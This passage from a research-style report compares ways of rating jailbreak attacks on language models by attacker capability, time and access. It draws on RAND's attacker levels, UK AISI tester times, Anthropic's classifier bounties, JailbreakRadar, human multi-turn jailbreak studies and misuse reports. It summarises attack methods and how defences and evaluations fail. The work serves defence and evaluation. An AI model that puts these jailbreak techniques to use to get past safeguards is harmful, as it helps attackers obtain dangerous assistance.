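Time also counts for more than expertise. An attack that takes over six months gets 19 points, enough on its own to make it Moderate, while one that needs experts in several fields gets only 8 and stays Basic if they finish within a day. This weighting suits a product that stays the same for years better than a hosted model, whose developer may have replaced the safeguards long before six months are up.

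Smartcard evaluators use a variant that scores discovery and reuse separately. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips and devices, compares the two schemes. The smartcard scheme gives up to 6 points for the time needed to work out an attack and up to 10 for the time needed to carry it out afterwards. The heavier weight on the second stage makes sense if the attacker has to repeat that work on every card. Expertise earns up to 7 points in the first stage and 6 in the second. A jailbreak that an expert found and anyone can paste would get points for expertise only in the first stage. The general methodology's single score does not show this difference, which matters a great deal for connected products, and GlobalPlatform calls attacks that scale "catastrophic".

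### RAND's five sizes of operation

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, ranks attackers by the size of the operation they can mount. It concerns the theft of a model's weights and draws on interviews with 32 experts. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reproduce the five levels, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC):

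| Level | Staff | Duration | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the organisation |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal tools, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but fewer resources |
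| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

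An operation belongs to a level if it is roughly as capable as the team described for that level, so a smaller team with more money could rank the same. Budgets grow faster than staff, with the amount per person rising from $1,000 at OC1 to $100,000 at OC3 and $1 million at OC5.

RAND defines the levels as nested and treats them as thresholds on a continuum. OC3 fits awkwardly because it includes both disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs, which have different strengths and require defenses that only partly overlap. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment.

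### Using RAND's levels for attacks through the interface

RAND's report excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs and any prompt injection that does not lead to code execution. It includes model extraction, which works through queries. The scale therefore covers some attacks through the interface, but not jailbreaks.

The descriptions of staff, time and money are easy to reuse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied all five attacker descriptions to a different target, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They asked experts to judge again which attacks each attacker could carry out, and they added six attack methods specific to know-how. Anyone who applied the scale to jailbreaks would have to repeat that work, because RAND's judgements about stealing a file don't show how hard it is to jailbreak a model.

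Many of the capabilities that distinguish the upper levels would also be of little use in a chat window. An OC4 operation can intercept communications, recruit spies and send people into buildings, but an attacker who can obtain the weights in these ways doesn't need a jailbreak. The definitions also mostly describe expertise in information security, whereas some of the best jailbreakers rely on their skill with language.

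The number of attackers also matters. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Few groups try to steal a given set of weights, but anyone with an account can try a jailbreak. A model that resists almost every OC1 attacker may therefore still be jailbroken by one of them. If 500 amateurs each have an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

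### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

Both schemes estimate what an attack would take. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) instead gives the hours that expert testers spent trying to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. The testers have found one for every system they have tested.

In the best-known result, the testers attacked two systems released six months apart, looking for jailbreaks for biological misuse. They took 10 minutes to find one for the older system and more than 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

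The 40-fold difference arises mostly because the tester only had to find and apply a public attack on the older system, but had to invent a jailbreak for the newer one. The result still favors the newer system, since a beginner could presumably have copied the public attack, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop the new one. But if someone published the new jailbreak, breaking the newer system might also take 10 minutes until its developer fixed the weakness.

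Under the Common Criteria, both attacks would get 0 points for time because each took less than a day, and only their expertise scores would differ.

The time also depends heavily on what the testers ask for and whose model they attack. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, gives approximate figures:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
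| One model, different topics | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The time needed to jailbreak a model differs 30-fold by topic, nearly as much as it differs between the two systems, which are six months apart. Developers often add classifiers to detect one kind of misuse and rely on the model's ordinary training for the rest. A single figure for "time to jailbreak" is therefore hard to interpret without the topic. Attackers can jailbreak open-weight models quickly because they can remove the safeguards.

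The UK AI Security Institute attributes the longer times mainly to the money and work that developers put into safeguards, not to smarter models. Using data from a public competition in which people attacked AI systems, it found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable targets resisted better, but their attackers were other models, which may be easier for a capable target to outclass than a determined person. The competition had human attackers but measured success rates rather than time, so neither result shows directly how capability affects the hours an expert needs.

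### The tests of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The AI company Anthropic measured effort on a larger scale by paying outsiders to attack its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes these safeguards as classifiers trained on artificial examples, which a model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier screened the inputs to a Claude model and another screened its outputs.

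Anthropic invited 405 people to the test and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best attempt answered six. One report that first looked like a success had exploited a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

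This prototype also refused many harmless requests, which makes attacks easier to resist. Anthropic later built a version practical to deploy, but the 4,720-hour figure applies to the prototype.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of this generation of classifiers found universal jailbreaks. It also describes three newer systems. An "exchange classifier" reads the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it, so it can catch an answer that looks harmless by itself. A two-stage version saves computing by sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The testers now had eight target questions, and an attack counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

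| System | Queries sent | High-risk attacks found | Queries per high-risk attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the previous generation answered all eight questions at that level of detail, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same and took 100 hours. High-risk attacks on the two-stage version took 33 hours on average, and none of those found in the bounty programme answered every question in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model.

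The final system adds a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, again judged by the stricter standard of detail. Cunningham and colleagues rate it the most robust of the four systems, and it flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

These numbers are less precise than they look. If the previous generation and the exchange classifier were equally vulnerable per query, and the 15 high-risk attacks were independent, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of them about 25% of the time by chance. The comparison favours the exchange classifier but does not prove that it is less vulnerable. The two-stage test also used different questions and a different reward structure.

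The results also depended on who did the testing. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Hours spread across many people also differ from the same hours worked by one team. Ten people working full time for three months put in about 4,800 hours, so the 2025 test had roughly the labour of an OC3 operation. If all 405 people had taken part, they would have averaged fewer than 12 hours each, and if only a quarter had, they would have averaged 47. The universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A professional team would share what it learned, while bounty hunters competing for a reward have a reason to keep partial successes to themselves.

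### Problems with effort as a measure

The time one expert team takes is a very small sample. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour of searching. A single search that takes 7 hours is then compatible with a true average of about 2 to 140 hours (a 90% interval). Luck could explain much of the gap between two models, though probably not all of a 40-fold gap. Davies himself calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

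The measured time also excludes any practice before the clock started. The institute's testers had been attacking models for about two years, and without that experience the work that took them 7 hours might have taken 70. RAND raises the same problem with estimates of attack costs. A state that already has the tools and staff can reuse them, so it pays much less for its next operation than a newcomer would.

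Labour is also different from elapsed time. The 100 hours for the exchange classifier are twelve and a half eight-hour days. An expert who works every day finishes within two weeks and scores 6 + 2 = 8 points under the Common Criteria, which is Basic. An expert who takes weekends off needs more than two weeks and scores 6 + 4 = 10, which is Enhanced-Basic.

Automation widens this gap. In the example with the guessed number, an attacker with ten terminals would need about 4 hours instead of 42 to make the same number of guesses. With the exchange classifier, testers sent 113,000 queries for each high-risk attack. At one query a minute, that takes 78 days around the clock, but a program with 1,000 accounts would send them in under two hours at the same rate per account. This comparison overstates the program's advantage, since people learn from each reply and a developer might notice 1,000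 similar accounts. Even so, the same number of queries can take very different amounts of time, so a test should record queries, working hours, elapsed time and money separately.

The most serious problem is that an attack, once found, takes almost no effort to reuse. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took 7 hours to find, the search time averages about 25 seconds per person.

### What effort still measures well

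Effort is continuous, unlike levels of access and skill, so it can separate attacks that those scales group together. The universal jailbreaks for the previous generation of classifiers and for the exchange classifier both came from outsiders with ordinary access, but one took nearly four times as many hours as the other (100 versus 27). Ratios of hours are also meaningful, while a skill score of 3 isn't three times a score of 1 in any useful sense.

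Evaluators can also compare effort over time if the same team keeps the same goal and standard of success. The team will improve, and Davies says his attackers have responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated methods. An increase in the time they need is therefore more convincing evidence of a stronger defence, because better attackers are taking longer. A decrease is harder to interpret, since the defence may have weakened or the team may have improved.

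Effort also deters attackers, because people give up on attacks that take more work than they are worth. Effort deters less when an attack is easy to reuse, but a developer can restore some of the deterrence by fixing jailbreaks quickly. If an attack takes 100 hours to find and works for five days, the attacker puts in 20 hours of work for each day of use. If it works for 240 days, that falls to 25 minutes. GlobalPlatform draws a similar contrast between smartcards, which their makers often can't update, and connected devices, which often get regular patches. A hosted model is like a connected device, while a model with open weights is like a smartcard, because the developer can't repair the copies that people have downloaded.

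None of these tests measured whether real attackers give up. The testers were doing a job or hoping for a reward, and according to the Common Criteria methodology, a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the expertise and resources the attack requires. An attacker who gives up on one model may switch to another provider's model, where the same jailbreak takes 30 minutes instead of 5 hours.

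Switching to a less protected model doesn't help an attacker if only the best-protected models can do what the attacker wants. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can therefore create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and others can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer shrinks as less protected models catch up. In late 2025, the institute estimated that closed models were four to eight months ahead of open ones.

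## Whether harder attacks succeed more, happen more or do more harm

An attack's level describes the capability it requires of the attacker. People easily read it as a measure of danger too, which would be right if attacks at higher levels succeeded more often, happened more often or did more harm when they succeeded. Each claim needs its own evidence, because how often an attack happens doesn't determine how often it succeeds or how much harm it does.

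### Seventeen jailbreaks under one protocol

To compare success rates on equal terms, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, ran 17 jailbreak methods under one protocol. They assembled 160 questions that break the usage policies of large AI providers, ten in each of 16 categories, and put them to nine models. Automated methods could revise a prompt up to 50 times per question, or take 500 smaller steps if they followed gradients. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. (This appears to be the comparison whose best result on Llama 2 Chouldechova and colleagues nearly matched by repeating plain requests.)

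The researchers sorted the methods into six classes by how the attacker produces the prompt. Some methods need more than black-box access and ran only on the five open models, so the averages below cover only those models.

| Class | How the attacker gets the prompt | Methods | Average success of each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | Copies it from a website | 3 | 35–41% |
| Obfuscation-based | Encodes, translates or rewords the question | 4 | 6–52% |
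| Heuristic-based | Lets a program vary a handwritten prompt | 3 | 53–85% |
| Feedback-based | Revises it using gradients or scores | 4 | 45–57% |
| Fine-tuning-based | Trains another model to write it | 2 | 34–39% |
| Generation-parameter-based | Asks the plain question under 50 different output settings | 1 | 68% |

Plain questions at normal settings succeeded 40% of the time on these models, more often than seven of the 17 methods. Chu and colleagues suggest that strongly trained models recognise the wording of a jailbreak and refuse because of it. Success also varied widely by topic. Across all nine models, plain questions about illegal activities succeeded 3% of the time, while those in a category on disclosing the use of AI succeeded 94% of the time. Jailbreaks raised the average success rate for illegal activities to 42%.

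On the open models, the five methods that need more than black-box access succeeded 55% of the time on average, compared with 40% for the 12 black-box methods. But the most successful method, LAA, is one that Chu and colleagues class as black-box. It makes random changes to a handwritten prompt and keeps the ones that help. It reached 85%, compared with 70% for the best method that needs more access. GCG, a gradient-following program of the kind in attack C, reached 57%.

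Effort didn't predict success either. GCG took about 36 hours to work through the 160 questions, and LAA about 11. Pasting a published prompt took negligible time, but the results varied. One prompt succeeded 99% of the time on Vicuna-7B and never on the two Llama 3 models.

The order of the methods also changed with the defence. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier, cut LAA's average success rate over all nine models from 87% to zero, because LAA starts from a familiar kind of prompt. With eight defences running together, GCG fell to 2%, and the most successful method, which replaces suspicious words with harmless-looking synonyms, reached 36%. An attacker who adjusted LAA to the classifier might do better, as the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues did against other defences.

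The models in this comparison are now old, and Chu and colleagues point out that more than 200 jailbreak methods exist. A larger computing budget might also have helped GCG more than the other methods. Still, the results contradict any simple rule that a method succeeds more often because it needs more access or time.

### People against programs in 2024

None of the 17 methods involves a person leading a long conversation, as attack B does. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, paid experienced testers to hold such conversations with models that had specialised defences. Up to three testers attempted each of 240 harmful requests, working separately for up to 30 minutes each with only a chat window. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, two of which used the model's weights, on the same requests.

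| Defence | People | All six programs combined | GCG, which uses the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 52% | 8% | 3% |
| LAT | 75% | 10% | 3% |
| DERTA | 88% | 68% | 35% |

The combined figure counts a request as broken if any of the six programs broke it. People also succeeded with 70% of the requests on a fourth system, CYGNET, whose developers had reported 0% for automated attacks in their own tests. Those tests may have used different settings, but the programs succeeded less often on CYGNET than on RR, while people succeeded more often. A developer who chose between the two systems based on automated results would have picked the one that people broke more often.

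The comparison is uneven, and Li and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that people are better attackers. The people could send several messages, and about 92% of their successes needed more than one, while each program had to succeed with a single message. The people also cost far more than the programs.

Li and colleagues' result is best read as a finding about the defences of 2024, which developers had tested mainly against single messages written by programs. Since then, reasoning models have become able to hold the conversation themselves, as Hagendorff and colleagues showed, and coding agents have improved the gradient-following programs, as in the *Claudini* experiments. Defences have also become stronger. The successful conversations in 2024 took 13 to 17 minutes on average, while the one universal jailbreak that testers found for Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100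 hours.

### How more access can produce a worse attack

A program with access to a model's complete weights can do worse than a person typing prompts. One reason is that the program typically searches for an input that makes the model begin its answer with a chosen phrase, such as an agreement to help, and the model may begin that way and still give a useless answer. A person is trying to get the answer itself and can see when it is incomplete.

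Programs also tend to produce unnatural text. In tests by Chu and colleagues, a filter that blocks improbable strings reduced GCG's average success rate from 57% to 9% and had no effect on the pasted prompts. A computed input may also work less well on models it wasn't developed on. When the researchers developed GCG prompts on Vicuna-7B and tried them on the other eight models, the prompts succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 40% for plain questions.

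The levels are still nested, because an attacker who has the weights of the model behind RR can stop using the program and type prompts by hand, perhaps succeeding 52% of the time instead of 3%. Worst-case success, the success rate of the best attack available to an attacker at a given level or below, therefore can't fall as the level rises, though an individual technique labelled "level 3" can have any success rate.

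### What attackers usually do

Few people defend the second claim, that harder attacks happen more often, and most practitioners believe they happen less often. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make the case for this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The title is a response to years of research on attacks that follow gradients, during which people in industry told the researchers that "real attackers guess".

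They argue on economic grounds that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so a defence can only increase the resources an attack needs, and an attacker will choose the method that works with the fewest. Computing gradients is rarely that method. The model is usually one part of a larger system, and the attacker may not know it is there. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, such as those that need many queries.

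Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by computed inputs of this kind. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. The researchers examined a small subset by hand and found decades-old tricks, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

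In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. The winners therefore looked more efficient by query count, although they may have spent far more working time. Researchers seldom measure that time. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning at the top four security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

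The phishing data, however, contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss a page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently passed it. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Attackers can also search automatically without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could follow much the same strategy as GCG by trying random changes and keeping the best. LAA works this way and outperformed GCG, so dividing attacks into "simple" and "gradient-based" leaves out a good deal of automated searching that falls between the two.

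Later works on generative models repeat the argument but add less evidence than readers might expect from their number. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), a guide for practitioners written mostly at IBM, advises testers to concentrate on attacks that occur in practice, which are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. This advice seems to rest on Apruzzese and colleagues, whose evidence predates the widespread use of chatbots. The reasoning still applies to chatbots, though, because gradient attacks need access to the model and a lot of computing, while an attacker can invent a persuasive message with little effort and adapt it to a new defence. *Attack Atlas* adds that testers should still examine unlikely attacks that would do severe harm.

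### Evidence from Microsoft's testers

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 80 test operations at Microsoft and found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that reads images usually refused harmful requests in text, but often complied when the testers wrote the request on a picture. They also note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than computed ones, which is at least indirect evidence about what people use.

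Professional testers' results show which attacks work, but not which ones criminals use. The word "simple" is also ambiguous in these accounts. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote prompts in a language with little training data to find out which internal functions a system had. They then planted instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote every prompt by hand and used no gradients, but the attack took several stages and an understanding of the whole system, so a ranking by skill would place it near the top. Evidence that attackers avoid gradients therefore shows something about their access and computing resources, but little about their skill.

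### Misuse reports and the attacks they miss

Developers' reports on misuse give a closer view of real attackers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), between February 2024 and October 2025 the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Most of the activity it describes is ordinary crime and propaganda carried out with some help from a model. For example, an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, tried to make its existing work more efficient and less prone to error. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) also mentions Russian-language groups trying to refine parts of their malware.

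The pattern was similar the following year. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who combine models with websites and social media accounts and sometimes use different companies' models for different stages. The cases include romance scams, fake legal services and covert influence campaigns, which Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes as following long-standing tactics. Many of these people may not have needed a jailbreak, because a request to translate a friendly message looks harmless even if a scammer sends it.

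These reports fit the view that most attackers use crude methods, but they include only the misuse that the developer noticed. Suppose 100 crude and 100 sophisticated groups misuse a model, and the developer detects half of the crude ones and 5% of the sophisticated ones. Its report will cover 50 crude groups and five sophisticated ones, so crude groups will make up 91% of those reported although they are only half of the total. The developer also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, where methods like attack C are easiest to use.

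Public lists of incidents can also overstate how often people use elaborate techniques for gain. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed documented "real-world" attacks on machine learning and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, to show that they were possible.

Easy attacks very probably outnumber hard ones, but nobody knows by how much, and the proportion can change. If attackers choose the easiest method that works, blocking pasted prompts will push some of them to harder methods and others to less protected models. Sophisticated attacks may therefore make up a small share only because simple ones still work.

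### Harm from easy and hard attacks

The harm an attack does depends far more on the request and the system than on the method, so an easy attack can do serious harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues connected a leading language model to ordinary speech software to build an automated scam system that could talk with its victims. They jailbroke the model with a single prompt that said nobody would be hurt and described some methods of persuasion. Such a system could take victims' savings, and the attack required no more access than any customer has.

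At the other extreme, an attacker with the model's weights and 36 hours of computing may obtain something worthless. In the category on disclosing AI use, GCG could at best extract answers that the models nearly always gave when asked directly. Rawat and colleagues mention a model that responds to a request for malware with nonsensical code. A test may record this as a successful jailbreak even though the code is harmless. Small open models are the easiest to attack with gradients, but they also tend to contain the least information about dangerous subjects.

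The same attack can do much more harm in one product than in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of one model used both as a creative-writing assistant and as a summariser of patients' records. Instructions hidden in a document might spoil a short story in the first product and alter or expose medical information in the second, though the attacker needs the same capability for both.

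Zahid and colleagues gave sophisticated attacks somewhat higher damage scores on average, but there were many exceptions. The scores were also one team's judgements and covered only education.

### The person behind the attack

A better argument for linking capability to harm is that someone who can mount a difficult attack often has other advantages, such as money, colleagues, equipment and patience. A criminal organisation can use a working piece of malware against thousands of companies, while a teenager with the same file may do nothing with it. If capable attackers do more with what they obtain, stopping them matters more than one would expect from their number alone.

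Li and colleagues used a published technique to make a model forget hazardous biology, then had people try to recover the knowledge. The testers were experienced jailbreakers but had no technical background in biosecurity. They found it so hard to jailbreak the model within 30 minutes that the researchers dropped the limit and let them work for 240 hours in total. They still succeeded less often than they had with the general requests. Someone without experience in the field may not know what to ask next, and the researchers suspect that attackers may need such experience to recover highly technical knowledge.

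But this is expertise in biology, while capability levels measure skill at attacking models. A microbiologist who pastes a published prompt carries out attack A, which is at the bottom of any ranking, but is far better placed to use the answer than a skilled jailbreaker who never studied science. A well-funded group can paste the prompt too, and if it works they have no reason to try anything harder. The link between capability and harm therefore depends on who the attacker is. The technique reveals little about that, so a developer who finds a crude attack in its logs can't conclude that the attacker was unsophisticated.

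The link also varies with the kind of harm. Expertise and equipment matter a great deal for a biological weapon, but hardly at all for harassment or a romance scam. Experts are better able to act on a model's answers, but they may gain less than that suggests because they already know much of what the answers would contain. The greatest risk might come from people who know enough to follow the answers but still need them.

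### What a level can be used for

Ignoring differences between victims and occasions, the harm to expect from an attack over some period is

attempts × success rate × average harm per success.

An attack's level measures the capability it requires, not how often it succeeds, how often it happens or how much harm it does. Suppose people paste a published prompt, a level 1 attack, 10,000 times. They succeed 2% of the time and do one unit of harm with each success, for a total of 200 units. An expert team tries a level 3 attack ten times and succeeds five times. The team does more total harm only if each of its successes does more than 40 units, and the levels don't help determine whether that is the case.

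The level does indicate how many people *could* make the attempt, which sets an upper limit on the first quantity. This is enough for some decisions. If two attacks produce the same harmful answer equally reliably from the same model, the developer should normally fix the one at the lower level first. Under nested levels, everyone who can carry out the harder attack can also carry out the easier one, and many others can carry out only the easier one. If the developer fixed the harder attack first, anyone using it could switch to the easier one.

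The rule no longer holds when the attacks differ in harm. A developer might reasonably spend this week blocking an expert's method for getting help with a weapon, and wait until next month to block a pasted prompt that produces rude poems. To justify that choice, it needs to estimate how severe each harm would be and have some idea, from account monitoring or outside intelligence, of who is attempting the attacks. The developer can use the required capability level to identify which attackers would still be a concern after it closed the easier routes.

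## What a test result at a level says about a defence

A developer who wants to know which attackers its safeguards would stop has to test the safeguards at each level. A 4% success rate at level 3 describes only the attacks that the testers tried. A level 3 attacker may have better ones, so the attacker's chance of getting through may be higher than 4%.

### Worst-case success

Suppose the tester has fixed the model, the defence, the attacker's goal, the number of tries and the way of judging success. Write s(a) for the success rate of attack a under those conditions and Sₖ, as before, for the set of attacks open at level k. Then worst-case success at level k is

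Wₖ = the largest s(a) for any attack a in Sₖ.

If the levels are nested, Sₖ₊₁ contains every attack in Sₖ and perhaps some others. Adding candidates can't lower a maximum, so

W₁ ≤ W₂ ≤ W₃ ≤ …

Real attackers can do better than this, because they can use different attacks for different requests. If one attack works on 30 of 100 requests and another works on 30 others, an attacker who has both can reach a success rate of 60%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends finding the best attack for each example and then averaging over the examples. This worst-case success rate also can't fall as the level rises, provided the attacker can run all the attacks within the level's limit on effort. The combined figure for six programs in the tests by Li and colleagues was of this kind.

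Random testing is a poor substitute for searching for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker would search for one.

### The resistance level

A buyer or regulator may still want a single number. The tester can then report the resistance level, which is the highest level at which worst-case attack success stays under a threshold the tester fixed in advance. If success reaches the threshold at level 1, the resistance level is 0.

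Here is the worst-case success for two invented defences:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence P | 1% | 3% | 6% | 90% | 25% |
| Defence Q | 15% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 25% |

With a threshold of 10%, P has resistance level 3 and Q has resistance level 0, although their averages are the same. A developer who mainly faces beginners would choose P. A developer who expects level 4 attackers might prefer Q, which stops about two thirds of their attacks, while P stops a tenth.

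The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two defences. At a threshold of 40%, P still has resistance level 3 but Q has resistance level 4, so a company that chose its threshold after seeing the results could make either defence look better. The right threshold depends on how severe the harm would be. A 10% success rate may be tolerable for attacks that elicit rude poems but far too high for attacks that elicit help with a weapon.

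Two companies can compare resistance levels only if they used the same goals, number of tries, standard of success and threshold. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a mismatched comparison to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

Testers can't run every attack, so they measure the best result among those they try, which is at most Wₖ. A measured resistance level is therefore an upper bound on the defence's true level. Failed attacks can't prove that a defence has resistance level 3, however many testers run, but a single level 2 attack that succeeds often enough disproves it.

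### When weaker attackers do better in a test

Worst-case success can't fall as the level rises, so if measured success does fall, something is wrong with the test. Suppose a tester reports attack success rates of 12% at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 8% at level 3. The level 3 attacker could have used the level 2 attack, so the figure for level 3 should be at least 30%. The tester should correct it and find out why the supposedly stronger attack did so badly.

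*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) contains a small example. The paper tested a defence that re-checks a request with the help of a caption for the attached image. One attack aimed at the caption succeeded in 24% of 50 attempts. When the researchers added a second attack to it, success fell to 2%, because the pushy wording itself set off refusals. An attacker who knows both attacks can leave the second one out, so the result for that attacker is 24%. (Even this may be too high, since most of the 12 successes were outlines of code and not working harmful programs.)

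Researchers learned to look for such reversals when they studied image classifiers. The usual attack followed the model's gradients, and some defences stopped it by making the gradients useless. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the classifier processes the picture. Rounding usually erases a tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack can't use it to choose a change. But an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8 can still push many of them to the next multiple. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by trying changes without using gradients.

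Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on useless gradients, which arose in three ways:

- a step in the defence, such as rounding, had no usable gradient;
- the defence made random changes, so a gradient calculated once was misleading;
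- the defence ran the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

The researchers repaired the gradients. Where a step hardly changed the picture, they calculated the gradient as if the step were absent. Where a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. The six classifiers they defeated completely were then right at most 9% of the time.

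Several warning signs would have revealed the problem earlier. Carlini and colleagues turned them into checks that a tester can run:

- An attack that improves its input over many steps should beat one that takes a single step.
- An attacker who may change the picture more should succeed more often, and one who may change it without limit should always succeed.
- An attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them, on nearly every individual picture as well as on average.
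- Doubling the length of the search should make no further difference. If it does, the search was too short.

The first three are versions of the rule that worst-case success can't fall. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item. Researchers can also overlook evidence they already have. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, describes a paper at a leading security conference whose own figures showed that its evaluation was faulty. The evaluation code had a bug, and changing one line reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. The researchers then added a component to the defence, and Carlini broke the new version by changing one line as well.

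For language models, a reversal still shows that the white-box test was weak, and that its low success rate is poor evidence of how an attacker who has the weights would do. Unlike with other models, it does not show that the defence has masked its gradients, because programs that use the weights often do worse than people even when the gradients are not masked.

Improving such a test may take little work. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work by Schwinn and Geisler on Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce meaningless text when a conversation turns dangerous. The original evaluation included an attack on the model's internal representation of the words. With three changes to that attack, Schwinn and Geisler succeeded every time on both released models.

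### The score in AI-STR-02

WDTA's AI-STR-02, whose four levels run from ordinary questions (L1) to inputs computed from the weights (L4), combines the success rates into one score:

S = 100% − (P₁R₁ + P₂R₂ + P₃R₃ + P₄R₄).

R₁ to R₄ are the success rates at the four levels, and P₁ to P₄ are weights that add up to 100%. A score of up to 60 is "Normal", 60 to 80 "Qualified", 80 to 90 "Good" and 90 to 100 "Outstanding".

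The standard gives example weights of 40%, 40%, 20% and 0% for closed models. Suppose attacks at L3 succeed 95% of the time and all others fail. The weighted success rate is 0.2 × 95% = 19%, so the model scores 81 and is rated "Good". For open models, the example weights are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. If attacks at L4 succeed 95% of the time and all others fail, the model scores 90.5 and is rated "Outstanding", even though anyone can download it and L4 attacks on it will nearly always succeed.

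WDTA weights the levels because some attacks are more likely than others, and there is a good case for that. If the weights match the shares of real attempts at each level, the weighted mean is the share of all attempts that succeed. A developer could use it to estimate how many harmful answers a model will give next month, and an attack that almost nobody tries should hardly affect that estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability under a threat model, which has to specify how often each goal comes up. Likelihood weights similarly specify how often attackers at each level come up.

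The likelihoods are hard to know. WDTA offers its weights as examples and cites no data for them. Reports of misuse are too incomplete to supply the data. The likelihoods also change in response to the defence.

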